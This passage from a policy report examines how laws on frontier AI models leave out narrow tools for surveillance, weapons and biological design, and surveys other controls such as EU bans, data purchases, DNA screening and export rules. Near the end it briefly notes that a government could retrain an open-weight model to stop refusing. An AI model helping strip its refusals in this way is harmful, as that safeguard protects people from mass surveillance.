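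The number of people affected would be a more sensible measure for many narrow tools. Heim and Koessler mention a European law on online platforms that places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for surveillance could set a threshold for the number of residents a system tracks. It would cover Xinjiang's platform but not the student project, regardless of model size. It would not suit weapons or biological tools, because one user may be enough to cause severe harm.

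### Is training compute a good filter for frontier models?

Even for general-purpose models, compute is only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They still favour compute as a first filter, because a company can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. They say regulators should then test the models this filter selects and base any expensive requirements on the results.

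Developers have also found ways to get more ability from less training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models at programming by working through problems at length before answering. It almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. New York's law originally covered models trained this way, but the March 2026 amendments removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

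The fixed thresholds cover more models every year. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI's projection that there will be about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged the European Commission to update its lower threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026.

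Most of the pressure for reform is therefore to cover fewer models. Maldonado wants a definition that changes as the best systems become more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever models they make. Either change might suit frontier models better, but neither would cover a small company that makes drone guidance.

### The case for frontier-only laws

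Supporters of these laws say leaving narrow tools out is deliberate and sensible. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential version of this case. It argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is deployed, and the abilities can spread quickly to others.

The first reason does distinguish frontier models from narrow tools. OpenAI was surprised by what one of its models could do before the Hugging Face break-in, whereas nobody expects a number-plate reader to write malicious code. The other two reasons apply at least as much to narrow tools, because people can easily misuse a face matcher and free copies of object detectors are already widely available. The three reasons support regulating frontier models, but they don't show that narrow tools need less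 attention.

The rest of the defence is that other laws should cover harms that depend on how AI is used. Heim and Koessler argue that many risks come from how people apply a model, and that discrimination in hiring or public services calls for rules on those uses, with no compute threshold. They think most requirements in a complete set of AI laws should not depend on training compute. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument about surveillance and the misuse of data. She argues that the frontier category would become a catch-all if frontier laws tried to cover these harms too. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they don't consider how to regulate narrow systems such as face recognition, and accept that harmful uses of AI may require new laws.

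This argument is convincing for most of the harms described so far. A law about Robodebt should deal with how an agency proves a debt, and it should apply equally whether the agency uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk. A law on AI models would be the wrong instrument even if it covered the software. But the argument relies on the other laws existing and working. A legislator who votes for a law limited to frontier models because "other laws" deal with surveillance has to check that they do, especially where the government is the user.

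Biological design tools fit this division badly. The frontier laws already name biological weapons as one of their main concerns, so preventing this harm is part of their purpose. A rule about uses adds little, because making such a weapon is already a serious crime almost everywhere, and another rule about software won't deter someone willing to commit it. The useful time to act is before a developer releases a dangerous tool for anyone to download. Frontier laws apply to language models at that stage, but they did not cover ESM3.

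## Which other rules reach narrow tools, and where do they stop?

Supporters of laws on frontier models say that other laws deal with harms such as surveillance and unfair scoring, and some do. Governments restrict certain uses of AI whatever the size of the model. They can also control the data a tool needs, the materials an attacker has to buy, the weapons an army may use and the equipment a company may export. Suppliers can also refuse to sell. These controls have stopped some harmful uses, but several of them exempt the armies, police forces and intelligence agencies that could do the most damage with narrow tools.

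### Uses that European law bans

The EU's AI Act has separate rules that depend on what people do with an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. These eight include social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, scraping the internet or camera footage to build face databases, and using biometric data to infer protected characteristics such as religion. The ninth ban, on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

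The police may not use live face recognition in public places, but member states can pass laws that allow exceptions. According to the European Commission, the permitted purposes are investigating 16 types of serious crime, finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, and preventing a terrorist attack or another threat to life. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must delete everything they collected.

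This ban covers matching faces as people walk past. A government that wants to know who attended a protest can usually wait until the next day, and if the police search their recording of it then, the Act treats the search as "high-risk", which means legal but subject to extra duties. The police need authorisation to look for a person under investigation, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts linked to an offence.

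Hungary came close to testing the difference after its parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and let the police use face recognition to identify attendees. Civil liberties groups argued that the system worked fast enough to break the EU ban. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise the participants. The Act may have contributed to that decision, but so may the size of the crowd.

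The high-risk rules also cover software that helps decide who gets jobs, loans and public benefits. Developers will have to test such systems for accuracy and provide for human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but earlier that year the EU amended the Act and postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. One reason was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October they had published one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said Brussels had only bought itself time.

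The delay also affects the police, because the requirement to get authorisation for searching stored footage is one of the high-risk duties. The table shows how the Act would apply if an EU country had used systems like those in earlier sections.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that match faces live in the street | Banned for the police, with exceptions | February 2025 |
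| A search of stored footage for a suspect | Legal, usually with authorisation | December 2027 |
| Software that predicts crimes from profiles alone | Banned | February 2025 |
| The Dutch model that scored benefit claims | Legal, with high-risk duties | December 2027 |
| Robodebt's averaging | Not covered, because it isn't AI | None |
| Lavender, or guidance for an armed drone | Not covered, because the use is military | None |

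The Act doesn't cover Robodebt because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Older laws don't have this gap. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined official records to flag possible benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory way in the childcare benefits scandal. These cases are good evidence that use-based law can work against a government, though the fine came years after families had lost their money.

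Enforcement is harder against a company abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of faces from the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total under data protection law. The French regulator imposed €5.2 million of that because Clearview had not complied with its first order. Fines for banned practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a police force that breaks the ban on live face recognition might pay nothing.

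The United States has fewer rules of this kind. Maldonado cites laws in Colorado, Illinois and California as the separate layer covering discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. California's rules on automated decisions come from a consumer privacy law that applies to businesses, not government agencies, and the Illinois amendments cover employment. These rules could help someone unfairly rejected for a job by software, but they would not stop a police department from logging everyone who attended a meeting.

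### Armies and intelligence agencies

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that such a system has to comply with the Act if the police also use it for ordinary law enforcement.

Other European law may still apply. In a 2020 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exemption from EU law covers only what governments do by themselves. If an intelligence agency gets its data from an internet provider, data protection law applies to that data, even where the AI Act doesn't apply to the software. But member states have no common definition of national security, and the court's attempt to separate it from ordinary public security is hard to apply. A government could call border control or a protest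 movement a matter of national security. China describes its campaign in Xinjiang as a fight against terrorism, which the European court gives as an example of a national security threat.

Britain, which has left the EU, has similar exemptions. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published a study of British intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences", and that they probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. Narrow tools can do most of this, although a general-purpose model would judge sentiment better. In 2025 the government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

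The study relies on leaked documents, public statements and procurement notices because the agencies disclose very little, so it is better evidence of their secrecy than of any particular use. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, British agencies need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to collect communications in bulk. This requirement mainly controls what they collect and when they may examine it, and places few limits on which software they use.

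How well such oversight works depends partly on the agencies' honesty. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held people's data unlawfully for several years from late 2014. The regulator learned of the problem in 2019 from MI5 itself.

### Data that the government can buy

American agencies often don't need a warrant for information that is for sale. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but many phone apps collect and sell similar information. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, gave the example of a weather app that constantly tracks its user's location. He said that in many areas of national security law, buying such data doesn't count as surveillance.

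Like Carlini and Patel, he thought that a shortage of analysts had limited the use of such data, and that AI would change this. Narrow tools are enough to work out where a phone is each night and which other phones come near it, while a general-purpose model could write a summary of each owner's life.

In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that purchased data includes sensitive information on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) says that the companies Palantir and Babel Street combine such data for federal agencies and use machine learning to search it for "suspicious activity". One Palantir app shows immigration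 officers a map of possible deportation targets and a score for how likely each address is to be current.

There have been several attempts to close this gap:

- **Congress.** In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted by 219 to 199 to stop the police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.
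- **Montana.** A 2025 law requires the state's own agencies to get a warrant for such data. It doesn't bind the federal government, and only about one American in 300 lives there.
- **Massachusetts.** The state senate passed a privacy bill that would restrict companies, and in February 2026 the lower house was considering similar legislation.
- **The Federal Trade Commission.** In December 2024 it announced a settlement that banned a large location data company from selling sensitive data, but with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

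For a state, restricting sellers, as Massachusetts proposed, seems more promising than restricting buyers, because a federal agency can't buy data that nobody is allowed to sell. Rules for buyers work only if agencies follow them. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies, including ICE, had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought phone location data.

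A ban on purchases would hinder programmes that track people through their phones and accounts. It would not affect footage from the government's own cameras or the tax and benefit records it already holds.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biological weapons need physical materials, and a supplier can refuse to provide them. Most large DNA companies screen orders and check who the customer is, but many do so voluntarily. The main industry group says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial DNA synthesis capacity. An attacker could still turn to companies outside the group, or use a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in their own laboratory.

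In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to order only from companies that screen. The rule didn't cover privately funded laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. The software patches that followed the study by Wittmann and colleagues show that companies can fix a weakness quickly once somebody finds it. But in a 2023 test that the FBI knew about, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got 36 of 38 suppliers to send harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The test showed that a supplier can have a screening system and still fail to stop a determined customer.

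Screening would work better if suppliers shared information. If each supplier independently had a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, a customer who tried ten suppliers would have a 65% chance of getting the order filled by at least one. But at least one of the others would almost certainly catch it, so a shared list of refused orders would expose the customer. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for suppliers to share data in this way.

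These checks apply equally to an expert with a design tool and a beginner with a chatbot, so they fit the danger better than a limit on training compute does. They don't help with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, but its inspections and trade controls focus on listed chemicals, and a newly designed molecule might not be on the list.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

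In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

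The members agreed that a group of experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the last night. By about two in the morning, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol had become a plan to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept, had become "elaborate".

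Løvold, who supports a treaty, regards the result as a defeat. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a majority of 98 countries in favour, though Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiation.

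Even a binding treaty might not cover most of the military harms described earlier. The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that a pilot locks on to a tank would fall outside that definition, because the pilot selected the target. So would Lavender, because an officer approved each name, even if he spent only 20 seconds on it. To cover Lavender, a treaty would have to specify how much checking counts as human control.

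The supporters could negotiate elsewhere without Russia and the United States, as governments did for the 1997 treaty against landmines. That treaty greatly reduced the production and use of mines, although neither country joined. But five members bordering Russia or its ally Belarus announced in 2025 that they would leave because they feared an invasion. Ukraine could face the same choice over any ban that covered its drones.

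### Selling surveillance abroad

Export controls let a government stop its companies from supplying tools for repression in other countries. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), exporters need a licence for listed items, such as equipment that intercepts mobile phone calls. They also need one for unlisted surveillance tools if the authorities tell them the buyer may use the tools for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

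This second rule applies only to tools specially designed for covert surveillance. A face matcher designed for airports or shops may not meet that description, although the customer could use it to look for dissidents. Under EU guidelines from 2024, the rule can cover face recognition in some circumstances.

The rules can work when they clearly cover the item. FinFisher, a German spyware maker, closed in 2022 after prosecutors began investigating whether it had sold software to Turkey without a licence. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold face recognition, cameras and emotion recognition software to Chinese customers, including police agencies. EU rules did not then require licences for those sales.

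American controls also target buyers. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to police agencies in Xinjiang and to several Chinese surveillance companies because of their part in the repression there. One of the companies was Megvii, which released the free object detector YOLOX two years later. The restrictions may have made it harder for Megvii to buy American technology, but they did not stop it from developing recognition software or giving it away.

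China is also a major exporter. A separate study by the "AI-tocracy" economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese face recognition, and even more so in years of domestic unrest. Western export controls can keep Western companies out of this trade, which is worthwhile in itself, but buyers can usually get a similar product from China.

### When a supplier refuses

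A company can set its own limits, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Its 2024 contract let the military use Claude for classified work such as intelligence analysis, with restrictions. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept similar restrictions. Pentagon officials later decided they could not accept these restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop many of them but insisted on keeping the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

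Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the Defense Department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Dean Ball said the government normally applies such designations to companies from hostile countries.

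The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for buying from someone else. Dwarkesh Patel, who supported Anthropic, said he would probably have refused the deal in the Pentagon's place, because an army can't let a private company switch off technology it depends on. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off satellite internet during a war that Congress had not authorised. But Patel objected when the government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms by harming the company's other business.

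The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any company that keeps control of how customers use its model.

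Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

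OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute, and accounts of its terms differ. Dean Ball said in March that it lacked the protections Anthropic had wanted and relied on technical safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that the two sides had explicitly agreed to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including analyzing purchased data about Americans, and that the contract prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI has published only excerpts, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

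Even on Barak's account, the agreement has large gaps. It doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. At first it left out the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and OpenAI promised to announce any change. It doesn't cover ICE or the FBI, which are not part of the Pentagon. Barak also expected that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets. He put more weight on the safeguards than on the agreement's wording, because OpenAI can build safeguards into the system and have its own engineers on site.

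Neither company's limits apply to narrow tools from other suppliers. The Pentagon could remove Claude from Maven and keep the computer vision, which the official quoted by CSIS said had already made targeting ten times faster.

### Do open-weight models make refusal pointless?

Patel argued that refusals can only delay surveillance. If the best closed models of early 2027 were good enough for this, he expected open-weight models to match them by late 2027 or 2028. A government could then run one on its own computers and retrain it not to refuse.

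The delay is now shorter than he assumed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Benchmarks may overstate how good open-weight models are if developers train them with those tests in mind, but the true gap would have to be several times larger than these estimates to change the conclusion.

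An American agency might reject a Chinese model and wait for the American one, but the six-month gap is about as long as the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. By the end of that period, an open-weight American model could be roughly as good as the version of Claude the Pentagon had given up.

For simpler work there is no delay. Patel estimated that watching every American camera would cost $30 billion a year, based on the price of open-weight models that already existed. Barak thought in March 2026 that current models could do, or nearly do, much of the tax authority's work. If he was right, and open-weight models lag by six months, they reached that level around September.

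The government also did not need to wait, because OpenAI signed within days of Anthropic's refusal. One company's refusal has little effect unless its competitors refuse too, and a joint refusal would be effective only until an open-weight model caught up.

Refusing can still be useful. Patel praised Anthropic's decision because it helped establish that Americans don't accept mass surveillance, and he thought this norm would be the main protection once the technology was cheap. The dispute also publicized a disagreement over contract terms that few people would otherwise have noticed. A government that runs its own model also needs chips, engineers and people willing to do the work.

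Patel suggested banning specific destructive uses of AI and limiting by law how the government may use it. He warned that officials can reinterpret such laws. For years, the NSA collected records of nearly every American telephone call under a law that allowed it to collect only what was "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some of the records might become relevant later. Officials could similarly get around a ban on "mass surveillance" by calling a programme something else. A rule that names an action, such as buying location data without a warrant, would be harder to reinterpret.
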